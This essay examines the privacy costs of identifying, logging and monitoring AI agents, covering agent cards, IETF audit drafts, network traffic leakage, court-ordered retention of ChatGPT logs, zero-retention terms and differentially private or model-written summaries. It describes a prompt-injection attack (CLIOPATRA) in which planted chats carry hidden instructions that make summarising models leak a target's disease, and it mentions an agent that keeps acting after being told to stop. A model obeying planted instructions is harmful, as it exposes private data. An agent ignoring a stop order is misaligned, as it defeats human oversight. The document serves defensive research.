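# Privacy costs of identifying and logging AI agents, and how to limit them

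## Why agents would be identified and logged, and what the records contain

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions with little human supervision. It can book a flight or move money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. Many proposals for governing agents would require each one to have an identifier and a log of its activity, so that investigators can trace harm to its source. But because agents act for people, a record of what an agent did often also shows what its user wanted. Measures that make agents accountable can therefore compromise their users' privacy.

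When a person asks an agent to pay the electricity bill, the agent must log in to the electricity company's website, read the amount due and send a payment request to the bank. The person is the user, meaning the individual or organisation that gives the agent its instructions. The company that runs the agent and offers it to users is the deployer. The electricity company and the bank are service providers, meaning they operate the outside systems that the agent uses. The bank sees only the payment request, but the deployer can by default see all the agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the agent. It may choose not to store any of them.

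*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes these actors and assesses ways to keep track of what agents do. It defines visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use agents. Chan and colleagues worried that agents take the human out of the loop. An agent can take many consequential steps before anyone notices, and it can start other agents to do parts of its task. It could also let people without much skill do harm that used to require expertise. Even when an agent is just paying the electricity bill, the bank may not know that software sent the payment, and the user may not notice for weeks that the agent paid twice. The paper considers three measures in response: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

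### Identifiers and agent cards

An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, or which particular agent it is. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of a deployer sending a bank a unique ID along with a payment.

Anyone designing such a scheme has to decide which outputs carry the identifier. An image can carry a watermark, though a hostile user may easily remove it. A request to a bank's software interface can carry an extra line in its header. The decision depends on the output's importance as well as its format. A purchase probably merits an identifier, while a request for computing power might need one only above a certain size.

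The designer must also decide who can see the information. In the electricity bill example, this could be the bank, the electricity company or both. Chan and colleagues add that spotting problems between agents may require letting other agents see it too.

The identifier's specificity probably matters most for privacy. A generic marker shows only that some agent was involved, which is enough to enforce a rule that software must not pass itself off as human. A unique identifier points to one agent, though trusting it may require cryptographic proof of the agent's origin. It makes an incident much easier to investigate, but it also makes it easier to gather the agent's separate actions in one place.

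An identifier on its own is only a label. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent card" for the further information a deployer might attach to it, and they list many possible contents.

| Part of the card | What it may hold | For the agent paying the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying system | Test results on its capabilities and dangers, past incidents, training methods, the models and components it depends on | The model's score on a security test |
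| This particular agent | Who or what started it, its goal, its tools and permissions, its lifetime, its sector, how many people it can affect, how easily humans can oversee it | Goal: clear the overdue electricity bill. May read email and pay from the current account |
| The people and organisations involved | The user, the developers, the compute provider, the service providers, any humans with whom the agent has interacted | The account holder, and the support worker the agent wrote to |

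Test results and past incidents are facts about a company's product, and publishing them reveals little about the user. The user's goal can reveal more. Even a goal that mentions an overdue bill discloses a little about the user's finances, and Chan and colleagues would have the card cover both the goal the user specified and the one the system appears to be pursuing. The card may also name people who never chose to deal with an agent.

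The main purpose of identifying and logging agents is accountability. If several people report that an agent is running a financial scam and its transactions carry an identifier, a regulator can match the identifier to the agent's card, find the deployer, and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. A service provider can act sooner by refusing any agent without evidence of adequate security. Refusal would also push people who run agents on their own computers, with no deployer to attach this information, to supply it themselves. That pressure would be limited, since such an agent could ignore the provider's software interface and use the ordinary website as if it were a person.

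### Monitoring and logs

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens and intervening when necessary. Software would do most of the checking, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to watch. If the agent tried to pay the electricity company ten times the usual amount, the deployer could pause the agent until the user confirmed the payment, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

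None of this requires anyone to keep a record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app, where a filter can delete a harmful message immediately whether or not the company stores the chat. When the paper came out, some cloud companies were already offering certain customers language models with automated abuse checks and no logging, although Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its no-logging provision.

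Monitoring catches only what a checker can recognise at that moment, such as a breach of a spending limit or a leak of sensitive data. Activity logs, which are stored records of some of an agent's inputs and outputs, can be used to find other problems later. They can be kept at different levels of detail. A sparse log holds high-level summaries or a sample of actions, and might record only that the agent paid a bill on 3 March. A fuller log lists each tool the agent used and what the tool returned. A regulator could go further and require the deployer to record all of the agent's behaviour in detail. The log for that one bill would then include the user's exact instruction, the contents of the account page, whatever the agent retrieved from its memory, and its written reasoning about which account to pay from.

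Investigators will usually want the detail. If the money goes to a fraudster, the bank's log contains a payment that looks valid. Investigators would look in the deployer's log to find out whether the user gave the wrong details, the agent misread the page, or a stranger planted a false instruction in an email. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs kept by service providers may give more insight into the effects of the service itself.

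Logs are also meant to help people notice harm that is delayed or spread thinly across many places, a purpose that is harder to reconcile with privacy. Chan and colleagues describe an agent with the ongoing goal of hiring whoever will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens CVs, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and then analyses how the new staff perform. A bias in such an agent could become entrenched before anyone noticed it, and the worst effects might be visible only by comparing many companies that hire this way.

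A log that the deployer deletes after a month is little use for investigating harm discovered later. The harm may also outlast the agent. A user can end one agent and start another with the same instructions and memory, so an investigator has to join the two logs to see the full history. Tracing a malfunction as it spreads between agents requires logs from all of them. These are reasons to keep records for a long time and combine them, which means someone must gather them before anyone knows which will matter. However, holding a person to account requires a name but perhaps only a few records, while detecting a diffuse harm requires a great many records and probably often no names.

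### When the agent stands in for the person

Chan and colleagues write that if agents replace humans in a wide variety of activities, information about agents "might be tantamount to information about the users of those agents". When people paid the electricity bill themselves, for example, the bank knew about the payment and the electricity company knew about the arrears, but neither knew much about the customer's reasons or what else the customer was doing that day. A deployer whose agent handles the bill, the email and the calendar could know all of this.

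Chan and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of what agents do passes through the deployer. They warn that a government or deployer could abuse this access to carry out unjustified surveillance or to sell personal data inappropriately.

This claim is conditional and rests on reasoning rather than measurement. In early 2024 the condition was some way from being met, and the paper noted that agents sometimes failed at simple tasks. The condition looks much closer to being met now. Flanagan (2026), writing in December in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes already using an agent to help manage various parts of life, and imagines people using theirs to find affordable housing or manage a medical condition.

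Chan and colleagues offered a range of options for recording agents, without rejecting the practice because of this or calling for it to start at once. They left open how far governments should mandate any of the options, and asked for more work on feasibility and on limiting the damage. They did commit to one rule of thumb, that the amount of information collected should rise with the risk of the activity. An agent that trades securities would be tracked more closely than one that pays a household bill.

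### Adoption and standards by late 2026

Only 21.9% of organisations that run agents give them their own identities, according to a figure cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). A further 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which work like a common password for software, and others let agents inherit a human's credentials. A service provider may then be unable to tell the agent from the employee whose login it is using. Otsuka and colleagues also reviewed the available standards in April and found none that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The standards are best developed for proving which program is making a request. The review found no deployed standard for passing authority down a chain of several agents.

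The simplest kind of identifier is in commercial use. According to *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, from the German legal blog Digitalisierung & Recht, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States since 4 November 2026, and its terms require it to disclose that it is a virtual assistant acting for a customer. This is a generic marker that lets the person who picks up know an agent is calling. The same terms make the user the "caller of record", with sole responsibility for the call.

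Some authorities, including privacy regulators, want more than that. According to *Wer KI-Agenten einsetzt, muss ihr Handeln gegenüber der Aufsicht belegen können* (Ladner, 2026), a paper from international data-protection authorities indicates that auditors will look for unique machine identities. Fisher (2026) of NIST, the US standards agency, argued in *Back to the Future* in August that agents need a strong identity foundation.

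Much of the technical work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's protocols. Its OAuth group maintains the protocol that lets a person give one application access to an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. Giving an agent access to a bank account is similar. In September 2026 the group held a series of online meetings, with more planned for October, on whether OAuth's assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the proposals are at different stages and that discussing one does not make it a standard.

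At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, which works on identities for running programs. Flanagan recounts a discussion there about whether an OAuth client identifier identifies a piece of software or one running instance of it. Chan and colleagues described this same choice about specificity, and the engineers who would have to implement it now face it. Flanagan doubts that every party to a transaction needs the answer, since a bank can establish that an agent has authority to pay without necessarily learning who granted it.

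The same meeting included a session on traceability called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested a session in May, arguing that existing logs and tracing systems each capture a fragment and give no common way to link what the user wanted, who passed authority to whom, and what happened as a result. The IETF declined that request on 6 July, according to its document history for AUDIT (2026), but had given the subject a session by November. The agenda set aside time for privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and a draft charter. The discussion was preliminary, and the rules barred anyone from presenting a draft solution.

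The fullest design so far is that of Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. They propose four types of record:

- Interaction records hold prompts, responses, approvals and refusals.
- Action records hold what the agent did at a service.
- Delegation records hold who gave authority to whom, and within what limits.
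- Authorisation transition records hold changes in permission, such as a user's approval of wider access.

Payments are one of the motivating cases, because an ordinary log typically records "payment executed" without connecting it to what the user asked for. In a sample action record, an agent creates a calendar event. The entry gives the time, the service, the operation, the agent's permission and when it expires, and an identifier for the user the agent acted for.

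Each record also carries a trace identifier, which it shares with every other record from the same task. Chan and colleagues had discussed logs that a deployer and a bank might each keep separately. With a shared trace identifier, an auditor could follow one request from the user's prompt to the bank's response. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the same identifier also makes it possible to correlate a user's activity across the services the agent uses.

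## How identifiers and logs expose the people who use agents

### Matching records across services

An identifier that helps an auditor link records would also help anyone else who obtained them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares such identifiers to cookies, small files that a browser stores and sends back, which let an advertising company with code on many sites recognise a visitor on each of them. Even if an identifier carries no information about what an agent has done, the services the agent deals with can record the identifier each time. If the agent stays active for a long time, those records could reveal a lot about its user's preferences.

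The software keys that agents use today usually identify a user to only one service. Chan and colleagues consider this a weakness, because when one service revokes a malfunctioning agent's key, the agent can still move to another service. They want deployers to be able to tell when complaints from several services concern the same agent. But if services can report an agent under a shared name, they can also trade records under that name, unless the agent has a different name at each service (a pairwise pseudonym).

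Flanagan gives an example of what someone could piece together. A user tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a set amount, and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out. Suppose the agent gives the same identifier to an airline, a payment firm and a calendar service.

| Service | What its own records might show | What it could learn by matching the identifier |
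|---|---|---|
| Airline | The passenger's name, the route and times, a request to carry oxygen equipment, a maximum fare | The trip is for a job interview |
| Payment firm | The cardholder's name, the price, the airline | The cardholder has a medical condition and is looking for work |
| Calendar service | An interview at another company on Tuesday, hidden from colleagues | The user's condition, and how much they were willing to spend |

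A data broker that bought all three sets of records could reconstruct most of the instruction and sell it to the employer.

The airline and the payment firm could have matched their records without the identifier, since both have the traveller's name. The identifier reveals most when a service would not otherwise know who the user is. If the agent had read a patients' forum and a salary comparison site that morning without logging in to either, the shared identifier would link those visits to the traveller's name.

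A person who booked the same flight by hand might leave a record of visits to several airline websites, but could keep the budget, the diagnosis and the wish for secrecy to themselves. An agent can respect a constraint only if the user tells it what the constraint is. It may then pass on parts of the instruction, for example by giving the payment firm a spending limit or stating the user's goal on its agent card. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose delegation records that would store such limits by design. Flanagan adds that these interactions may also reveal which decisions a person was willing to delegate.

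The longer an identifier lasts, the more services can match. In *IDs for AI Systems*, an identifier belongs to an "instance", which is roughly one chat session. A user who opens a new chat therefore gets a new identifier, which would break many of the links. However, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded session should keep its old identifier, and that an instance's identifier should link to those of any agents that started it or that it started. They intend this for cases such as a scam in which investigators need to find the one agent that directed many others to make phone calls. The same links would also connect the tasks that an ordinary user's assistant carries out.

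Services that recognise an agent may also try to influence it. Chan and colleagues mention that advertisers might get an agent to recommend their products to its user, and that political actors might use the agent to try to sway the user's vote.

### The deployer's table of users

Linking an identifier to a person requires a table that matches identifiers to accounts, and the deployer is the obvious party to keep one. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit a security flaw to steal the table, and that an overreaching government could force the deployer to reveal who uses particular agents. An employee with access to the table could also misuse it.

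The table may be small compared with the logs, but it can link names to records that other organisations hold. Someone who already had the calendar service's records would need only the table to identify the people in them. Deleting the deployer's own logs would not prevent this if the table and the services' copies still existed.

The same table makes it possible to hold a user to account. Without it, a deployer might still be able to shut down an agent running a scam but could not tell the police whose agent it was.

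An outsider could sometimes identify the user without the table. Chan and colleagues point to incident reports, which may contain timestamps and details of what an agent did. If a report lists faulty requests that an agent sent to a clinic's booking page at 9:14 on a Tuesday, the clinic may be able to work out which patient the agent was acting for.

Chan and colleagues also warn that once identifiers exist, there may be pressure to add more information to them. If certain patterns of activity correlated with abuse of a service, providers would have a reason to collect data on those patterns from everyone. They suggest that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it. They concede that anyone who obtains the identity could pass it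 on.

Extra information about users could also let services rank them and turn some away. A pattern might correlate with fraud only because both have some other cause, and innocent people would then lose access. Chan and colleagues compare this to software for detecting toxic language that is biased against African American English. They offer no measurements to support their warning that data collection will grow, but it is fairly plausible because each addition could look reasonable to the people making it.

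### What network traffic gives away

An observer can learn a good deal about an agent's task without any identifier or log. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested this in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), using agents that answer a question by visiting many websites. They assumed that the user runs the agent on their own machine and that the observer is an internet provider, an office firewall or something similar. The observer can see which domains the agent contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges with them, but encryption hides the full web addresses, the pages and the user's prompt.

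The attack works because the observer can run the same sort of agent. Jeong and colleagues gave agents prompts from public collections of search tasks and recorded the domains they visited. One of the agents, GPT-Researcher, visited between 65 and 78 domains per prompt on average, depending on the collection. The researchers then showed a language model five examples of a prompt with its list of domains, gave it a new list, and asked it to reconstruct the prompt. Another model graded the reconstruction from 0 to 1 on whether it described the same kind of task, the same type of source and the same subject. These are the average grades for 20 test prompts from one collection:

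| What the observer could see | Same task | Same type of source | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the domains | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Full web addresses | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 40% of the domains | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 10% of the domains | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Domains from the real task and five decoys | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The paper's headline figure, that the attack recovers "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in prompts, matches the first two grades in the top row. It does not mean that 73% of the prompts were recovered. The observer was better at inferring what kind of thing the user wanted than at identifying the exact subject. Grades were lower on one of the other collections and for two other open-source agents.

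In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues tested what an observer could learn about a person over a simulated week. They took 50 invented people with 32 traits each, picked five traits per person, and had a model write prompts reflecting those traits across seven sessions. They ran the attack on 35 of these people. After three sessions, it had inferred 6 to 10 traits with a similarity score above 0.7 for most of the 35. After seven sessions, it had usually inferred 12 to 14, and at most 19.

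The highest average score was 0.98, for health insurance, but if most of the invented people had insurance, an observer could score well by guessing that everyone did. Traits that the researchers had not written into the prompts often scored above 0.5, which could reflect real leakage or the same kind of guessing. Real users might reveal less than the invented people, whose prompts a model wrote to reflect their traits, but an observer could also watch real users for much longer than a week.

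This study's results bear on agent identifiers and activity logs, though it involved neither. A log without page contents may still list the sites an agent contacted, and a log with full web addresses would give an attacker more information than the internet provider had. Profiling someone over a week also requires knowing that all the sessions belong to the same person. Jeong and colleagues suggest that an observer could link them by IP address, which identifies an internet connection. A persistent agent identifier would probably link them more reliably, since it would stay the same when the user changed networks.

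Decoy tasks reduced the leakage but took extra time and bandwidth. Visiting fewer sites also helped, and the model-graded quality of the agent's reports barely fell when the researchers cut the number of domains to a tenth. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the only robust protection is at the network level, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another company's servers. The VPN company can then see the domains, and the researchers include VPN providers among their possible observers.

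### Courts and stored conversations

A deployer may also have to hand its records to a court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organisations later sued it too. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduces their work. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI gave no assurance that it would do so. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

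OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, said it had to keep preserving the logs, according to the legal news service Law360. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it fought the demand for indefinite retention and has since restored users' control over their chats.

The parties then argued over how many conversations the plaintiffs could see. The news organisations had asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI later objected to producing the whole sample and offered to search for the relevant conversations instead. Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found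 that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, given the limited sample, the de-identification and an existing protective order.

OpenAI had delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and the company produced a less heavily redacted version on 22 January. Anyone who uses redacted logs to investigate agents could have the same problem.

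Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million more logs. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had compiled a de-identified set of 78 million conversations by June 2023, and its staff used such sets to evaluate ChatGPT's output. OpenAI had therefore kept the conversations for its own purposes before they became evidence in a lawsuit.

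In July, the plaintiffs asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press, 2026). They allege, among other things, that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, including over a million of those chosen for the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). As of 2 November, the court had not yet ruled on summary judgment in the copyright case (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

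The rulings concerned logs of chatbot conversations and do not settle what would happen to an agent's logs, but much of the reasoning could apply to them. According to the News Plaintiffs' quotation of the January ruling, Stein found the privacy interest weaker than in a wiretap case because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which retained them in the normal course of business. Both points would often be true of a deployer's record of an agent's work.

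An agent's log can include people who, unlike its user, have not chosen to disclose anything to the deployer, such as someone whose email the agent read. The log may also be hard to de-identify, since the details of a booking can point to a person even after the name is removed. And a litigant could request records from the deployer and from services the agent used, such as an airline or calendar service.

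The preservation order shows a weakness in any safeguard that depends on deletion. A deployer can promise to delete an agent's logs after 30 days, but a court may order it to keep them, even in a dispute unrelated to the user. This risk doesn't apply to records the deployer never created.

### Dependence on a few companies

People who do not want a deployer to see their activity can run an agent themselves, on their own computer or on rented hardware. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) suggests that compute providers, the companies that supply the hardware, could be important partners in overseeing large deployments of such agents. A handful of companies rent out most of the world's cloud computing. If agents came to handle much of commercial and private life, and most ran on those companies' machines, requiring those companies to watch for dangerous agents could let them observe much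 of society.

How much a cloud provider would learn depends on what it had to check. A record of who rented the hardware and how much they used would reveal little about any particular task. Network traffic would reveal more, and Jeong and colleagues name cloud providers among those who could exploit it. A provider that could read a running agent's memory could see almost everything the deployer sees.

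Running an agent at home avoids the need for a compute provider, but services may not accept the agent. Chan and colleagues warn that if services require identifiers and individuals can't easily get them, people who run their own agents could be locked out or forced to use a deployer. Using a deployer would give a company access to inputs and outputs that had previously stayed on their own machine.

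*IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments with identifiers, and says that services should still admit agents without them, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they can make. But identifiers could become a requirement in practice even if no one imposes it. The paper's precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, which gradually became the norm without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

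Chan and colleagues propose helping people who run their own agents with something similar to Let's Encrypt, which automated getting the certificate a website needs for HTTPS. This would help if services required only an identifier, but not if they admitted only agents from certified deployers. If certification also required activity logs, a deployer that stored nothing would not qualify, and its customers would have to switch to one that kept records of what they did.

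## Limiting what is logged, how long it is kept and who can read it

### Collecting less

A deployer that has to keep logs can still choose what goes into them. Chan and colleagues propose collecting more information when the activity is riskier. To judge risk, they suggest looking at how the underlying system performs in safety tests and at the field in which the agent works.

A deployer that scales its logs to risk will keep its fullest records in areas where people tend to want the most privacy, such as medicine and finance, unless it also leaves out some of the content. These fields are risky partly because mistakes in them can badly hurt an individual.

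*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) breaks each use of a tool into parts, which shows what a deployer could leave out of its logs. The parts include the chain of people and agents behind the request, the operation, the service it targets, the limits of the agent's authority, the time, and the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in. When an agent books a doctor's appointment, the arguments might be the patient's name and the reason for the visit. A deployer could discard them and record only that an agent with permission to make bookings made one at a certain clinic at 9:14.

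That record would show if an agent had made forty bookings in an hour or carried on after its permission had expired, but not if it had booked the wrong patient. It might not be very private either. Jeong and colleagues' attack worked from domain names alone, and anyone who sees the name of a fertility clinic can guess why the patient went there.

### Checking without storing

A deployer can also check each action as it happens and store nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer business customers something close to this, under the name zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses under this arrangement once it has returned the response. OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but leaves customers' content out of them if it has approved the customer for zero retention. Both sets of terms have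 exceptions, which stood as follows in late 2026:

| | Anthropic (December) | OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Newest or riskiest models | Claude Fable 5 and later Fable and Mythos models require 30 days' storage, unless Anthropic authorises otherwise or the customer uses a newer arrangement described below | OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a model for particular customers, with written notice |
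| Agents that the company hosts | Transcripts stay until the customer deletes them | Stored data stays until the customer deletes it |
| Flagged content | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years | OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review |
| Outside tools the agent uses | The tool's own policy applies | The tool's own policy applies |

The exception for hosted agents matters most here. A single request to a model is over when the answer comes back, but an agent in the middle of a long task has to keep track of what it has done, and the company hosting it stores that history. Customers who host Anthropic's agents can have zero retention, but then they store the transcripts themselves. Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention on consumer plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI never has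 either.

The companies have also found that checking interactions without storing them misses some of what they want to catch. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a checker that discards each interaction can't connect the pieces. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of storage with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds the case of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

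Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, objected to the storage. Both companies responded by letting customers hold the records. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them and sends any warnings to the customer's staff for review. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

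These arrangements keep the records away from the deployer's employees, but the records still exist. A customer such as a bank now holds a log of what its staff did with the agent, and a court could ask for it. Sending warnings to the customer also works better when someone has stolen the customer's login than when the customer is misusing the agent. Hosted agents are still not covered, since Anthropic's hosted service does not run sessions under the new arrangement.

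### Deciding who can read the records

Once records exist, the deployer can limit who sees them and how much each party sees. Chan and colleagues distinguish the granularity of access from its quantity. Granularity is the level of detail a party sees: summary statistics only, individual records with the user's identity removed, or records that identify the user. Quantity is how many records the party can see: all of them, those that match an approved search, or particular records it has given a compelling reason to see. Each party should get the minimum access it needs for a legitimate purpose.

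The two choices are separate because some people need to know a lot about one event and others need to know a little about many. Three parties might be treated like this:

| Who is asking, and why | Detail | Number of records |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher studying whether hiring agents favour some groups | Aggregated: interview rates for each group | Statistics drawn from all the records, with no access to single ones |
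| A regulator looking into reports that agents pay bills twice | De-identified | Those matching an approved search for repeated payments |
| A fraud investigator tracing one stolen payment | Identifiable | Only those for that payment, on request |

Chan and colleagues would let an investigator learn a user's identity after showing a compelling need, getting a third party's approval, or both. They accept that a regulator may sometimes need names in bulk. For example, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects the identities of traders above a certain volume so that it can add up one person's trading through several brokers. It could not tell from de-identified records that two accounts had the same owner.

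All this depends on who grants access. By default that is the deployer, which may want to sell the data or hide an embarrassing incident. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts as an alternative, in which users, or representatives accountable to them, would decide who could use the records and for what. They give the idea one sentence and don't explain how users would choose their representatives. The representatives would also struggle to judge a request about a technical malfunction without expert help.

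### Adding noise to statistics

Publishing only totals is safer than releasing records, but totals can still expose people. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations with 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium". Even if the company withholds the "high" category for being too small, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation.

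Differential privacy, which Chan and colleagues suggest for summary statistics, deals with this by adding random noise. Suppose a deployer wants to publish how many times its agents called a medical booking tool last week. It first works out the most that the count could change if it removed one user and all of that user's calls. This number is the sensitivity. It then draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and falls away evenly on both sides, and adds it to the count. The spread of the distribution is its scale, b:

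b = sensitivity / ε

The deployer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. Including or excluding the user's data changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. Setting b to sensitivity/ε ensures this because, under this distribution, changing the true count by the sensitivity changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b).

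At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65. Someone who thought it was 50% likely that a neighbour had used the booking tool could become at most about 62% sure after seeing the figure. The noise needed for this depends on how many calls one user can add:

| Most calls one user can add | b at ε = 0.5 | Noise stays within this range 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | About ±6 |
| 50 | 100 | About ±300 |

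If the true count is 4,000, an error of 300 is probably tolerable. But if the deployer wants a figure for a small town where agents made 40 calls, the same noise would obscure it, and the published count could easily be negative. Even with b = 2, a count of 4 would be too inaccurate to use. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a count of 4 may describe one or two people, whom the noise is meant to hide.

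Busy agents make the problem worse, since an agent that looks for a cancelled appointment every minute makes 1,440 calls a day. Without a limit on calls per user, no fixed amount of noise would be enough. The deployer therefore has to count each user's calls only up to a cap, such as 50, which makes the total too low when many agents are busy. A cap of one keeps the noise small, but the total then shows only how many users made calls.

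The cap also has to apply to each user rather than each agent, since one person may run several. To enforce it, the deployer has to know which agents belong to the same person, which is the linking information that other safeguards are meant to avoid. The protection weakens with repetition, because the values of ε add up. For someone whose agent used the tool every week, a year of weekly figures at ε = 0.5 would give a total ε of 26, and the formal guarantee would then mean very little.

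### Summaries written by a language model

A count can only answer a question that someone thought to ask. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations without staff reading them. It works in four main steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for example, what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details.
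2. Software groups similar descriptions and drops any group with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those graded 1 or 2.

Anthropic (2026) has since tried this as a way to give outside researchers access. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used about 250,000 conversations to study their own questions. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, a coding agent, so the pilot covered agents as well as chatbots. The researchers received descriptions and counts but no conversations, which reduced accuracy. Some questions that had worked on a public dataset produced misleading categories on the real conversations, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody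 could read them.

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave a privacy group at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone from them. Anthropic reports that the group could not identify anyone, but linked one summary to a popular open-source project through phrases that the project's software had left in the summary.

The audit looked at summaries of ordinary conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) considers an attacker who plants conversations. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. If the system drops groups smaller than 50, the attacker submits 49 chats that mention the known facts and contain hidden instructions to the models. When the target's chat falls into the same group, the group reaches 50 and is kept, and the instructions cause the summarising model to include the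 disease. When the target's chat falls elsewhere, the system drops the planted chats and the attacker learns nothing, so the attacker rarely gets a wrong answer.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real conversations. When Alibaba's Qwen models read and summarised the chats, the attacker named a disease for 65 of the 100 targets and was right 98% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, the attacker named a disease for 17 targets and was right about all of them. When the attacker had to answer for all 100 targets and used a language model to interpret the summaries, it got 39 right with Claude, compared with 22 from guessing without summaries.

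The attack gets harder as the system analyses more conversations. In tests with Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. A real study would use more conversations than that, but exposing a few patients among 100,000 people would still be a serious breach.

Annamalai and colleagues gave the automated privacy check 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. It gave more than half of them the top grade, often on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender were common information. In a separate test closer to an agent's work, the researchers recovered secret software keys from 56 of 100 requests to build and publish an app, though these requests told the model to keep the key unaltered.

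Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant the chats, which would also have to be picked by random sampling and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the design in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already submit very large numbers of conversations to Claude.

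Anthropic's side of this argument is stronger for an attack on one chosen person. If a study samples one conversation in a hundred, the attacker can plant thousands of chats so that enough are sampled, but the target's own chat still has only a 1% chance of selection. That protection comes from the sampling, and the models' efforts to remove private details add little to it. An organisation that summarised all of its agents' logs would not have that protection.

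Annamalai and colleagues also attacked URANIA, a similar system that uses differential privacy. With Claude models, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. Both ε values are much too high to offer a good privacy guarantee in practice, and URANIA's summaries were already noticeably less useful at such values.

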